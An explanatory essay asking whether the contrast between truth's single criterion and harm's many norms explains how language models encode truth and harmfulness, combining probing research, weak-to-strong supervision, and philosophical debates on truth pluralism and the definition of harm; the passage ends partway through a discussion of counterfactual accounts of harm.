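# Many norms of harm and one criterion of truth: does the difference explain how language models represent them?

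## The argument and the measurements it is about

A large language model is a program that learns to continue text by training on a very large sample of human writing. Developers then train it further to answer questions, follow instructions and decline dangerous requests. As the model processes a sentence, it computes long lists of numbers, and researchers can often tell from these numbers alone whether the sentence is true or whether a request is harmful. Developers could, for example, use these signals to catch a false answer or block a request that the model should have refused.

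A language model's signals for truth and harm may not have the same form. Truth seems to be a single property, while people call things harmful for many different reasons. If the model's representations reflect that difference, it should have a compact signal for truth and a scattered set of signals for harm.

### Two labelling tasks

Imagine an annotator labelling two piles of text. For each item in the first pile, the annotator answers the question "Is this statement true?" Marks and Tegmark (2023) built such a pile for *The Geometry of Truth* out of short, uncontroversial sentences. It includes the false statement that sixty-one is larger than seventy-four and the true statement that the Spanish word "nariz" does not mean "giraffe". Other sentences place a city in a country, or join two such claims with "and" or "or". Checking them takes different kinds of knowledge, but the annotator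 always applies the correspondence criterion, by which a statement is true if and only if it describes things as they are.

The question for the second pile is "Is this request harmful?" Five items might look like this:

| The user asks for | Norm at stake | What could change the label |
|---|---|---|
| A way to injure someone without leaving marks | Bodily injury | The user trains forensic doctors |
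| A former colleague's home address | Privacy | The colleague runs a business from it |
| A joke about one nationality being lazy | Fairness | The joke is an exhibit in a study of prejudice |
| An explicit sex scene | Sexual propriety | The user writes adult fiction |
| A place to buy cannabis | Legality | The user lives where shops sell it legally |

People may label all five "harmful" for largely unrelated reasons. Injuring someone need not invade anyone's privacy, and consenting adults can share an explicit story without leaving anyone worse off. A label has normative heterogeneity when people apply it by several norms rather than one, and "harmful" looks like a clear case.

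Real labelling schemes are just as mixed. *Llama Guard 3 Vision* (2024), which describes Meta's filter for unsafe exchanges, puts violent crime, defamation, specialised advice, privacy, intellectual property and sexual content on one list of hazards. A grading prompt in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) combines stereotypes, violence, illegality, bad advice, self-harm and dark humour into one score from 1 to 5. Some labels also depend on context. The annotation guidelines in *AEGIS* (2024) exempt medical and sex-education material from the sexual category. The privacy category in the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) includes country, state and municipal law, so two annotators in different cities could both apply it faithfully and disagree. Ordinary raters also respond to more than one kind of consideration.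 In *PluriHarms* (2026), both imminent dangers and duties of rights or fairness raised harmfulness ratings.

Some of the contrast comes from how the examples were chosen, though. Marks and Tegmark deliberately excluded ambiguous and controversial statements from their main datasets. A set that included "Murder is wrong" and "That film is funny" would look much less uniform, and truth pluralists hold that statements in different domains can be true in different ways. A set of harms limited to bodily injuries would look uniform too. All cases of harm may even share a feature that explains why they count as harm.

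### The argument in four steps

Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. Truth has one criterion.
2. Harm has several criteria, which vary with context and culture.
3. A model's internal structure mirrors the structure of the criterion it learns.
4. So a model should have one direction for truth and many directions for harm. (A direction is, roughly, a pattern in the model's internal numbers that grows stronger as the property does.)

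The whole chain of argument is a reconstruction, but its premises about truth and harm closely resemble claims that Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) made in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They proposed that an AI assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. They called honesty "more objective" than the other two, and wrote that what counts as harmful varies across people and cultures and with the time, the place and the user. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) repeats both points. Askell and colleagues added that all three criteria are at least somewhat subjective, and they drew no conclusion about a model's internal workings. Their definition of honesty includes well-calibrated confidence and candour about the assistant's own abilities, as well as true statements.

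Developers' own documents show a similar but less clear contrast. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a review of such documents, describes harmlessness as mostly a list of things to avoid: stereotypes, offensive language, explicit content, personal information and unqualified advice. It describes truthfulness in terms of factual correctness, but also lists made-up facts, conspiracy theories and common misconceptions as things to avoid.

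The only part of the argument specific to language models is the mirroring assumption, the claim that a model's internal structure follows the structure of the criterion. This is plausible because training rewards a network for separating examples with different labels. A single internal quantity can separate them if a single rule produces the labels, but the network probably needs five detectors if the labels come from five unrelated rules.

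However, five detectors can feed one signal. A model that must refuse both the injury request and the request for a home address needs only one final decision, and training on the pooled label pushes the network to merge harms that fall under different norms. Truth could have several representations despite its single criterion, because comparing 61 with 74 and locating a city draw on different knowledge, and the network may not represent the two results in the same place.

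Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, offer an account of the truth direction that does not rely on criteria. They trained a one-layer transformer on data in which true statements occur next to true ones and false next to false, so the truth of one statement helps to predict the next. The network memorised individual facts within a few training steps, but began to separate true from false along a line only much later. Experiments on full language models fitted the same pattern. On this account, the truth signal is unified because true statements tend to occur together in text. Harmful text may also occur together (a page with one slur on it probably has others), in which case a unified harm signal could form however many norms the word "harm" covers.

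### Activations, directions and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each token has a list of numbers at each layer, 4,096 in a typical model with 32 layers, and every layer adds to the list it receives. An activation is the list that the model computes at one layer for one piece of text. Since a text has many tokens, researchers have to choose which token's list to use, often the last one's. This choice affects how the activations group. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that activations group mainly by harmfulness at the last token of the user's instruction. A few tokens later, after the formatting markers that follow the instruction, they group mainly by whether the model will refuse.

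An activation is a list of numbers, so it can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A direction is a line in that space along which a property such as truth increases. The simplest way to find a truth direction is to subtract the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. If activations had only two numbers, and true statements averaged (3, 1) while false ones averaged (1, 1), the difference of means would be (2, 0), so truth would increase with the first number and the second would be irrelevant.

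A linear probe learns a direction through training. It multiplies each entry of the activation by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and turns the sum into a probability. The weights form a direction, but not always the one that subtraction gives. Marks and Tegmark point out that a trained probe can tilt away from the truth direction to avoid interference from another feature that overlaps with it. In their tests, difference-of-means directions generalised about as well as trained probes and changed the model's output more when the researchers intervened on them. A fair comparison of truth with harm should therefore use the same method for both.

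All this assumes the linear representation hypothesis, that models represent properties as directions. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that such a claim has a definite meaning only for a stated model, layer, dataset and definition of the property. Their best example is a small network that other researchers trained on moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a piece was black or white were only 62–75% accurate, while probes for whether it belonged to the player to move or the opponent reached 99%. Someone who had tested only for colour might have concluded that the network has no linear representation of the board. Similarly, scattered directions for "harm" could mean that the model sorts requests by a related property that doesn't match the annotators' label.

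Three measures recur in this research.

**Cosine similarity** measures how closely two directions align. It is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles, and -1 if they are opposite. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions usually have a cosine within 0.03 of zero, so a cosine of 0.2 is far above chance but still far from full alignment.

**AUROC** is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so a probe can keep a high AUROC on a new kind of text even if its cut-off is in the wrong place and its accuracy has fallen sharply.

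**Effective rank** describes a whole group of directions. Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, trained 55 probes, one for each of 55 kinds of harm such as employment scams and racial hate. To summarise them, they stacked the 55 directions into a table and applied singular value decomposition. This procedure finds the direction that accounts for as much as possible of the group's total squared length, then the best direction at right angles to it, and so on. If σ₁, σ₂, … are the sizes of these components in descending order, the effective rank is the smallest number m for which

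(σ₁² + … + σₘ²) / (σ₁² + … + σₙ²) ≥ τ,

where n is the number of directions in the group and τ is a share that the researcher chooses, such as 95%.

Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, computed a single harm direction per layer from different random splits of their data, and the results agreed with cosines above 0.97. The pooled direction is therefore a stable estimate, but the agreement does not show whether fraud and hate speech share a direction, since every split contains the same mixture of categories. The categories behaved differently along the pooled direction. The signal for disguised attacks on the model's safeguards appeared around layer 7 and rose steadily, while the signal for social stereotypes appeared around layer 19 and rose unevenly.

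### One direction or many: a worked example

Whether a group of directions counts as one or many is a matter of degree, as a simple mathematical model illustrates. Suppose each category of harm has a direction that is the sum of a part shared by all categories and a part specific to that category. The shared part has length g. The specific parts all have length s and are perpendicular to the shared part and to one another. This form is an old one in machine learning. *Low-Rank Multitask Learning based on Tensorized SVMs and LSSVMs* (2023), for example, describes classifiers for several related tasks as a common set of weights plus an offset for each task.

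Multiply two category directions together entry by entry and add up the products. Everything at right angles drops out, and what remains is g². Each direction has squared length g² + s². The cosine between any two categories is therefore

g² / (g² + s²).

For the effective rank, take n categories. The total squared length is n·(g² + s²). The strongest component has a squared size of n·g² + s², because the shared part adds up across all the categories, and each of the remaining n − 1 components has only s². So the top direction carries a share of

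(n·g² + s²) / (n·(g² + s²)).

With 55 categories, as in the study by Shah and colleagues, the numbers come out as follows.

| g ÷ s | Cosine between categories | Share of top direction | Effective rank at τ = 50% | Effective rank at τ = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2% | 28 | 53 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 21% | 21 | 52 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 51% | 1 | 50 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 90% | 1 | 28 |
| 4.4 | 0.95 | 95% | 1 | 1 |

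If the shared and specific parts are equally long, the same 55 directions have an effective rank of 1 or 50, depending on the threshold. A top share of 95% needs a cosine of about 0.95 between categories, which means that they have nearly the same direction. The result also depends on whether researchers subtract the average direction before the decomposition, as is common in statistics. Subtracting it removes the shared part, so no direction stands out, however large g was.

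The cosine also affects how well a probe for one category works on another. In this model, applying the probe to another category multiplies the gap between harmful and harmless scores by the cosine. If the gap on the probe's own category is three standard deviations and the scatter is bell-shaped with equal width in every direction, the AUROC is 0.98 on that category and, at a cosine of 0.5, 0.86 on any other. A probe along the shared part alone would score 0.93 on all 55 categories. A general harm detector can therefore work quite well even though half of each category's squared length lies outside the shared part.

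Researchers make the same split in real models. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) obtains a general harm direction by contrasting harmful and harmless prompts pooled over all categories, then removes it from each category's direction to get a category residual. Real residuals need not be equally long or at right angles to each other, so the table is only a guide to scale. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026), which studies how a model's answer to one question affects its next answers, computes the shared direction for each pair of questions by averaging over other domains only. This is a sensible precaution, because a direction included in the average would resemble it partly for that reason.

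A shared part can also come from the baseline. Shah and colleagues contrasted all 55 categories with the same ten safe prompts. As an extreme case, suppose the average activations of the categories and of the safe prompts are all equally long and at right angles to one another, so that they have nothing in common. Subtracting the safe average from each category's average still adds the same component to every difference. That component serves as g, with g equal to s, so the cosine between any two categories' differences is 0.5.

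Some researchers have begun to check whether a shared baseline makes two directions look more alike. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reports an angle of 75 degrees, a cosine of about 0.26, between a direction for harmful requests and one for requests about the model itself, each measured against ordinary prompts. A classifier trained only on these two kinds of request could still tell them apart. The difference between them is therefore real, but how much of the overlap comes from the baseline remains open. Marks and Tegmark's truth datasets have less of this problem because each contains its own false statements in the same template as the true ones. Agreement between two truth directions is therefore better evidence of a shared property than an equal cosine between two harm directions measured against the same safe prompts.

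### Why the shape matters for weak labels

Weak labels are training labels from a supervisor that errs more than an ideal judge would. Developers may come to depend on them as models produce work that people cannot check. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this problem at OpenAI using a small model as the supervisor. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a large model on those labels, including the mistakes. Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when the large model becomes more accurate than its supervisor. The usual measure is the performance gap recovered. If the supervisor scores 60%, the large model scores 70%, and it would have scored 80% if trained on correct labels, the large model has recovered half of the gap.

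A unified representation ought to help here, because the labels then only have to identify something the model already represents. Random mistakes do little damage in that case. If a supervisor flips 20% of the labels at random in a balanced dataset, the difference of means shrinks to 60% of its length, but on average it still points the same way. Consistent mistakes are worse. A supervisor that labels every privacy violation harmless gives the large model no correct examples of that category. The labels for violence and fraud can make up for this if all harms share a large common part, but not if privacy has a direction of its own. Consistent mistakes are the main concern, because Burns and colleagues stress that weak models' mistakes are harder to deal with than uniform random noise.

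Their results fit this picture only loosely. When supervised by a GPT-2-level model, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks. Large models recovered much less when predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Preferences mix many norms, which could be part of the reason, but the tasks differ in many other ways, and Burns and colleagues did not explain the difference. They also found that training can create the linear structure that the argument treats as given. On a subset of the language tasks, linear probes trained with correct labels averaged 72% accuracy on the original model and 78% after the researchers had trained the model on weak labels.

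A strong student does not always beat its supervisor. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained a strong model on a weak image classifier's labels for pictures with kinds of distortion the classifier had not seen in training. For 11 of the 19 kinds, the strong model did worse than the weak one. In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun (2025) analysed a simplified network mathematically and found that, with plentiful data, the student corrects the supervisor's mistakes early in training but can lose the gain if training goes on too long.

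Better training would not remove one difficulty with harm. Measuring how much of a gap has been recovered requires correct labels. The facts supply these for statements about cities and numbers, but annotators in different countries may disagree about whether the cannabis request is harmful without either making a mistake by the norm they were applying. "Weak" therefore has no meaning until someone chooses a norm, and a model that departs from its supervisor's labels may have corrected an error or switched to a different norm.

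## Whether truth has one criterion

Step 1 of the argument, that truth has one criterion, looks like the safest of the four steps, since an annotator can ask the same question of any statement: are things as it describes them? Philosophers disagree about how much this shows. Some think there is nothing more to truth than this, while others think that what makes a statement true depends on its topic.

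### The schema and what it leaves open

According to the correspondence theory of truth, a belief is true if and only if it corresponds to a fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truth* (2006) illustrates a modern version with the belief that the opera singer Samuel Ramey sings. The belief has two parts, Ramey and singing, and it is true because the world contains a fact with the same parts in the same arrangement. The belief that he dances is false if no fact joins Ramey to dancing. Philosophers who doubt that facts are objects give a similar account using what words refer to and describe. For them, "Ramey sings" is true if the name refers to someone and that person does what the verb describes.

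The correspondence criterion claims less than either version, because it takes no position on what facts are or how statements match them. Barer still is the schema

"p" is true if and only if p,

in which any statement can take the place of p. "The cat is wet" is true if and only if the cat is wet. In the 1930s the logician Alfred Tarski proposed that an adequate theory of truth for a language must imply one such sentence for every statement in it. A few rules can be enough. Given the truth conditions of the simplest statements, a rule that "A or B" is true if and only if A is true or B is true, and a similar rule for "not", fix the truth conditions of infinitely many compounds.

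Most sides accept the schema, apart from worries about paradoxes such as "This sentence is false", so it cannot settle the dispute between them. Deflationists hold that nothing needs adding to it. They think people need the word "true" mainly to generalise. For example, someone who says that everything the Pope says is true endorses many statements without repeating them. Deflationists deny that truth has any nature for a theory to discover, unlike water, which turned out to be H₂O.

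A deflationist can therefore agree that truth has one criterion, since one schema covers every statement, and still deny that truth is unified in the way the argument needs. "The cat is wet" is true if a certain animal is wet, and "Speeding is illegal" is true if a certain law is in force. These two conditions have nothing obvious in common. Under the schema, asking whether a statement is true is just asking about the statement's subject, so the truth of "This request is harmful" depends on whichever norms "harmful" covers. The mirroring assumption in step 3 requires a property that true statements share and that a model could come to represent, which the schema alone does not provide.

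### Where correspondence fits badly

Correspondence is a natural candidate for that property, but it suits some topics better than others. A wet cat is an object with a feature that anyone can check. Numbers have no location, so it is harder to say what "7 + 5 = 12" maps onto. Laws exist because people made them. "Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street" seems true although Holmes never existed. The philosopher J. L. Mackie found mind-independent moral facts too "queer" to believe in.

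The main rival, the coherence theory, has the opposite problem. It counts a belief as true if it belongs to a system of beliefs that support one another. This seems reasonable for arithmetic or law, but the belief that the cat is wet could belong to such a system even if the cat were dry.

Michael Lynch, a leading truth pluralist, calls this the scope problem: each substantial theory of truth works for some kinds of statement and fails for others. Pluralists respond by letting each theory keep the area where it works. They have suggested assignments such as these:

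| Statement | What would make it true |
|---|---|
| This cat is wet | Correspondence to the facts |
| 7 + 5 = 12 | Coherence with the axioms of arithmetic |
| Manslaughter is a felony | Coherence with a body of law |
| This cat is funny | Superassertibility |
| Causing pain is bad | Superassertibility |

Superassertibility is a term from Crispin Wright, whose work in the 1990s revived pluralism. A belief is superassertible if it is justified and would remain so however closely people examined it and however much more they learned.

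As Douglas Edwards points out in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pluralist Theories of Truth*, people use moral sentences much as they use factual ones. They negate them, put them after "if", and admit to having been mistaken about whether eating meat is wrong. Such admissions are hard to make sense of on the simpler view that moral and comic remarks are neither true nor false, because there would be nothing to be mistaken about.

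W. V. Quine and Mark Sainsbury thought that the scope problem rests on a confusion. The differences between trees, cruelty and humour are enough to explain why "This is an oak", "That was cruel" and "Keaton is funnier than Chaplin" seem so unlike, so "true" need not mean something different in each case. Similarly, footballers can score from a corner kick or off a defender's foot, but scoring a goal is the same property either way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pluralist Theories of Truth* (2012) judges that pluralists have not yet answered this objection adequately.

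The objection supports step 1 but may undermine step 2, because someone could similarly argue that bruises, leaked addresses and insults differ from one another while "harmful" means the same thing in each case. A defender of the whole argument would have to explain why this reasoning works for truth but not for harm.

### One concept or many

"There are many kinds of truth" can mean at least two things. Edwards distinguishes the concept of truth, which every competent user of the word has, from the property the word refers to. People had the concept of water, a clear liquid that fills lakes, long before anyone knew that the corresponding property is being H₂O.

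On the more extreme reading, there are many concepts of truth, so "true" would mean one thing in physics and another in ethics, much as "bank" has different meanings in sailing and finance. Edwards doubts that anyone has ever held this view.

Wright's developed position is that there is one concept of truth, but different properties can count as truth in different areas. A list of platitudes, or near-obvious principles, defines the concept. For example, to assert something is to present it as true, a true statement can lack justification, and every statement that can be true has a negation that can be true. For Wright, a property counts as truth in a given area if each platitude still holds when the property is substituted for "true". Correspondence to the facts meets this condition for statements about ordinary objects. Such a statement can, for example, correspond to the facts without being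 justified. A different property might meet the condition in arithmetic.

Lynch proposed two versions of a theory on which truth is a single property as well as a single concept. In the earlier version, the platitudes about truth describe a role, and truth is the property of having some property that plays this role. Lynch came to doubt that this second-order property itself satisfies the platitudes. In the later version, truth is the property that essentially has the features the platitudes describe, and correspondence or superassertibility manifests truth by having those features among its own. Wright objected that, on this theory, being manifested in correspondence is an essential feature of truth. Correspondence would then also have to be manifested in correspondence, which makes little sense.

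Edwards prefers to compare truth to winning. A chess player wins by checkmate and a runner by crossing the line first, but both have the property of being a winner. Likewise, different properties could make statements true in different areas without being identical to truth.

Strong pluralists hold that no truth property belongs to every true statement, which contradicts step 1 if step 1 is about properties. Moderate pluralists, including Lynch and Edwards, accept that all true statements share at least one truth property, so truth pluralism does not always conflict with step 1.

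One argument for a universal property is that truth seems to set a single standard for belief on any topic. Ferrari (2021), in *Alethic pluralism and the value of truth*, doubts that the standard matters equally everywhere. People care much more about settling moral disagreements than disagreements about taste, and Ferrari attributes this partly to a difference in the value of truth itself between the two areas. But people may care more about moral disagreements because the stakes are higher. A mistaken belief about whether an act is cruel can hurt someone, which is rarely true of a mistaken belief about whether olives are tasty. People also care less about minor facts than about important ones, and nobody concludes from this that there are two kinds of factual truth.

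### Mixed inferences

The best-known objection to strong pluralism comes from Christine Tappolet and begins with a simple inference:

1. This cat is wet.
2. This cat is funny.
3. So this cat is wet and funny.

The inference is plainly valid. On the usual account, this means that the conclusion must be true whenever all the premises are. Suppose that premise 1 is true by correspondence and premise 2 by superassertibility. If "true" has a different meaning in each, the argument equivocates, like one that moves from river banks to savings banks. Wright's single concept of truth avoids the equivocation. But a valid inference is supposed to preserve truth, and strong pluralists have no single property that the premises share and the conclusion could inherit. It is also unclear in which way the conclusion is true, since half of it concerns water and half concerns comedy.

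Some replies use many-valued logic, which allows more than two truth values. For example, a statement could have the value 2 if it is true by correspondence, 1 if it is true by superassertibility, and 0 if it is untrue. "A and B" would take the lower of the two values and "A or B" the higher. "This cat is wet and funny" would then have the value min(2, 1) = 1, so it would be true in the way that comic statements are. JC Beall suggested that pluralists call an inference valid if the conclusion has one of the true values whenever all the premises do. The cat inference is valid by this definition, because its conclusion can have the value 0 only if a premise does.

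Tappolet replied that having one of the true values is a way of being true that all true statements share. The scheme also makes "Heat is molecular motion and manslaughter is a felony" true in a purely legal way, although its truth depends just as much on physics, and it needs a further rule for negation.

Edwards proposed that a mixed conjunction is true in a third way, because each half is true in its own way. Aaron Cotnoir objected that this says too little about what the third way is. Other pluralists accept a universal property but play down its importance. If T₁, …, Tₙ are the ways of being true, one can define

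U(p) if and only if T₁(p) or T₂(p) or … or Tₙ(p).

Nikolaj Pedersen offers pluralists two ways to deal with U. They can deny that it is a genuine property, arguing that the things that have it need not be alike in any other way. Or they can accept it as genuine but derivative, since a statement has U only because it has one of the other properties.

Strollo (2026), in *Strong Alethic Pluralism and the Fragmentation of Logical Validity*, argues that the problem comes from a conflict between strong pluralism and the traditional account of validity, regardless of which account individual pluralists accept. Zhang (2024), in *A quasi-deflationary solution to the problems of mixed inferences and mixed compounds*, defends strong pluralism against both problems.

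Tappolet's objection is a good reason to believe in a universal truth property, but that property could be as thin as U, which is just being true in some way or other. A pooled harm label has the same form, since it applies to any request that violates at least one norm, such as a norm of bodily safety, privacy or fairness. If U is enough to make truth unified, then the pooled label makes harm unified too. Step 1 therefore needs a thicker truth property to establish a real contrast between truth and harm.

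### Correspondence in several patterns

Gila Sher's *Correspondence pluralism* (2023) offers a thicker account of truth, which starts from what people need truth for. They want to know the world as it is and often get it wrong, so they need a standard that compares statements with the world. Coherence only compares statements with other statements. Sher therefore holds that truth is correspondence in every field, but that the pattern of correspondence depends on the part of the world in question, how people get to know it, and the language they use to describe it.

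"Everest is a mountain" is true because the name refers to an object and the predicate refers to a property that the object has. In arithmetic the connection is less direct. Suppose one person sits at the front of a room and two others at the back. The front group has the property of having one member, the back group has the property of having two, and the combined group has the property of having three. Sher regards these properties as real features of the room. However, numerals look like names for objects, and Sher sees no evidence that such objects exist. The numeral "2" therefore refers to a posit, a convenient stand-in, which is linked to the real property of having two members. "1 + 2 = 3" is true because joining a group of one to a separate group of two yields a group of three.

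In ethics, "Saving Johnny's life is moral" is true if and only if the act accords with the relevant moral values. Sher argues that values can be objective even though they depend on minds. The argument can draw on Kant, who based duties on human rationality and freedom, or on Mill, who based morality on human well-being.

Law was the pluralists' best case for coherence, and Sher's *Functional Pluralism* (2005) disputes it. Lynch had argued that legal truths cannot correspond to anything independent of minds, because people make the laws. Sher answers that people make tables too. A claim about the speed limit in California can correspond to a statute in force there in a given year. Lynch had also criticised coherence as too permissive, because mutual support does not make beliefs true. His example was the set of beliefs that God exists, that God wrote the Bible, that God is never wrong, and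 that the Bible affirms all this. Sher points out that if coherence is too weak to be truth in general, it is also too weak to be truth in law or morals.

*Functional Pluralism* also raises a problem about the boundaries between domains. "Causing pain is bad" combines a physical notion, a mental one and a moral one, so anyone who assigns each statement to a single domain has to choose among them. Sher avoids the choice by distinguishing between kinds of words instead of kinds of statements. "Causing", "pain" and "bad" each connect to the world in their own way, and the truth of the sentence depends on all three connections.

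This is the most promising defence of step 1 across all subjects, and Sher notes that it counts as a single-truth theory by the standards of pluralism's usual critics. But naming a mountain, standing in for a number property and being sanctioned by a value are very different relations, united mainly by the fact that something in the world determines whether a claim is true. Anyone who doubts that moral values are objective will also doubt that correspondence applies to ethics. Sher also allows several moral values to bear on one act and sometimes to override one another. So even if "This request is harmful" is true by correspondence, it may correspond to a verdict that several norms jointly produce, which means that one criterion of truth is compatible with many norms of harm.

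### What makes a statement true and how people find out

In *Reclaiming Pluralism from the Truth Pluralist*, Cheryl Misak (2026) defends the unity of truth from a different starting point, making three objections to multiplying kinds of truth. It is a cumbersome way to address the practical problem of how people inquire into different subjects. It requires an elaborate metaphysics in which ethical, causal and mathematical properties make the various statements true. It also invites the suspicion that only correspondence is real truth, and that superassertibility and coherence are the best people can manage where truth is out of reach.

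Misak's complaint about multiplying concepts applies to the view that there are many concepts of truth, which Edwards thinks nobody holds, and it has little force against Wright's developed position. The suspicion that some truths would be second-rate is harder to dismiss, because it applies equally to the view that there are many truth properties. A pluralist has to show that "the joke is funny", if true by being superassertible, is as fully true as "the cat is wet". Showing that superassertibility satisfies the platitudes about truth may not convince someone who already thinks that correspondence is special.

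Misak's own theory draws on the pragmatists C. S. Peirce and Frank Ramsey. On this theory, a belief is true if no further experience or argument would overturn it, so that it would continue to guide people's actions well. There is one concept of truth, but what counts as getting things right differs between perceptions, causal laws and moral judgements. Some questions may also have no single answer. Misak suggests that there may be no fact about whether to give $1,000 to Oxfam, a local food bank or Doctors Without Borders, although giving it to a neo-Nazi party would certainly be wrong.

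For step 1, the most useful part of this is Misak's distinction between what truth is and how people assess what is true. "Criterion" can mean either the condition a statement must meet to be true or a test people use to find out whether it meets that condition. Step 1 is about the condition. People check that a cat is wet by touching it, that 61 is smaller than 74 by counting or calculating, and that "nariz" does not mean "giraffe" by asking a Spanish speaker. Observation, proof and testimony are very different methods, but that does not imply three kinds of truth. Similarly, two fact-checkers who reach opposite verdicts may agree about what would make the claim true and disagree only about the evidence.

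Not everyone sharply separates truth from verification. Verificationists hold that to be true is to be verifiable in principle. On that view, a claim that there is uranium in a region too distant for anyone ever to inspect may be neither true nor false. Most people would say that it is one or the other and that nobody will ever know which. Misak's theory also ties truth to inquiry, but less tightly than to any particular method, since it concerns what inquiry would show however far it went.

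Separating the condition for truth from the methods of assessing it weakens the link between steps 1 and 3, because a language model's internal structure might reflect the methods rather than the condition.

### Restricting both domains

The theories come closest to agreement on ordinary empirical statements. Sher treats these as the simple, direct case. Pluralists keep correspondence as one part of their account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Correspondence Theory of Truth* notes, and typically apply it to ordinary objects. Deflationists accept the schema for these statements as for all others, and Misak does not object to saying that a true belief fits the facts, as long as this isn't taken as a full analysis. The claim that factual truth has one criterion is therefore about as secure as a philosophical claim can be.

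However, the word "factual" excludes comedy, taste and morals, where the case for several kinds of truth is strongest. Even the sentences Marks and Tegmark used are not all of one kind by a pluralist's standards, because they include comparisons of numbers and claims about what words mean.

Harm can be restricted in the same way. Suppose that annotators call a request harmful if and only if answering it would make it more likely that someone is physically injured. The request for a way to injure someone without leaving marks still gets a different label when the user trains forensic doctors, but only because the likely consequences differ. The norm stays the same, just as the criterion of truth stays the same when the cat dries off. Annotators would have to decide how likely the injury must be, but truth labels require similar decisions, such as how damp a cat must be to count as wet.

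Some exceptions would remain. Surgery and boxing both injure people, but most people would not call a request for help with either harmful. Excusing them means considering consent or expected benefit as well as injury. Annotators could restore a single criterion by counting every injury, but this would depart from what people ordinarily mean by "harmful". Harm within a narrow domain would still look much more unified than the five requests in the opening table, and perhaps almost as unified as factual truth.

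A fair test of the argument should compare truth and harm across equally broad domains. Researchers could compare factual truth with bodily injury, or truth across facts, law, comedy and morals with harm across safety, privacy, fairness and propriety. If they compared factual truth with every kind of harm, part of the expected difference would come from their choice of data.

One difference remains even when both domains are broad. The schema derives the truth condition of any statement from the statement itself, so anyone who understands "Manslaughter is a felony" knows what has to be the case for it to be true. But someone can fully understand a request for a former colleague's home address and still not know whether to judge it by privacy, legality or the risk of violence, because requests don't contain the standard for judging them.

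## Whether harm has one definition

The meaning of "harm" might provide a standard for judging requests, even though the requests themselves don't contain one. If all harms share some feature, annotators who seem to apply several norms may be applying only one, and step 2 of the argument, that harm has several criteria, would be false.

Moral philosophers have recently worked hard to find such a feature. In 2012 Ben Bradley listed what a definition of harm should achieve, and Rabenberg accepts most of the list in *Harm* (2015). The definition should agree with clear cases, apply to animals as well as healthy adults, be compatible with any theory of what makes a life go well, and not assume that harming is wrong. It should also identify a common core, because a list of harms would not explain why each item is on it.

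### Worse off than without it

The leading candidate for a common core is the counterfactual comparative account. In the version that Hanna (2015), in *Harm: Omission, Preemption, Freedom*, defends, it comes to this:

An event e harms a person S if and only if S would have been better off without e.

Let W(e) be S's actual level of welfare, and W(not e) the level S would have had in the closest possible world without e, meaning the course of events most like the actual one in which e does not happen. Then e harms S if and only if

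W(e) < W(not e),

and the natural measure of the harm is the difference between the two.

The definition of harm as being made worse off than one would otherwise have been covers many cases. It usually fits people who are beaten, lose their savings or are stalked, although they lose quite different things. It also allows that earthquakes can harm people and traps can harm mice. It is compatible with the view that welfare is pleasure and with the view that welfare is getting what one wants. It even covers death, which deprives people of whatever good their lives would still have held.

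The account concerns overall harm, not harm in some respect, which philosophers call "pro tanto" harm. Life-saving surgery is painful and invasive, so it does the patient pro tanto harm, but it leaves the patient better off overall.

### Harms that would have happened anyway

Bradley rejected the account because of two kinds of case. In one, Batman dies of a heart attack just before a flaming cannonball would have killed him. Without the heart attack he would have died a moment later, so W(e) and W(not e) are practically equal, and the account implies that the heart attack did not harm him. This is hard to accept, because the heart attack killed him. Such cases, in which one cause produces an effect that another would otherwise have produced, pose the pre-emption problem.

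The same problem arises if a chatbot tells a user how to injure someone without leaving marks, and the user would otherwise have found the instructions on a website. The victim is no worse off than if the chatbot had refused, yet most annotators would still call the request harmful.

Hanna replies that the heart attack harmed Batman in some respects though not overall. On a standard view, an event harms someone in some respect if it is bad in itself, brings about something bad or prevents something good. A painless heart attack would do none of these things if a cannonball was about to kill Batman anyway. Hanna therefore adds that an event can also harm someone in some respect if it belongs to a group of events that together do one of these things. The heart attack and the cannonball together deprived Batman of his future. Bradley conceded that this reply is somewhat plausible, because a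 man who knew he was about to die either way would have little reason to care which of the two killed him.

A case from Alastair Norcross is harder to explain away. Bobby Knight, a basketball coach known for his temper, is angry with a philosopher called Phil and chokes him. Without the lessons of his anger-management classes, Knight would have dismembered Phil instead. Phil's welfare might be 10 if Knight left him alone, 4 after the choking and 0 after a dismemberment. On the counterfactual account, the choking benefits Phil because it leaves him at 4 when he would otherwise have been at 0. On this reasoning, violent people could make their assaults beneficial just by becoming so violent that they would otherwise have done something worse.

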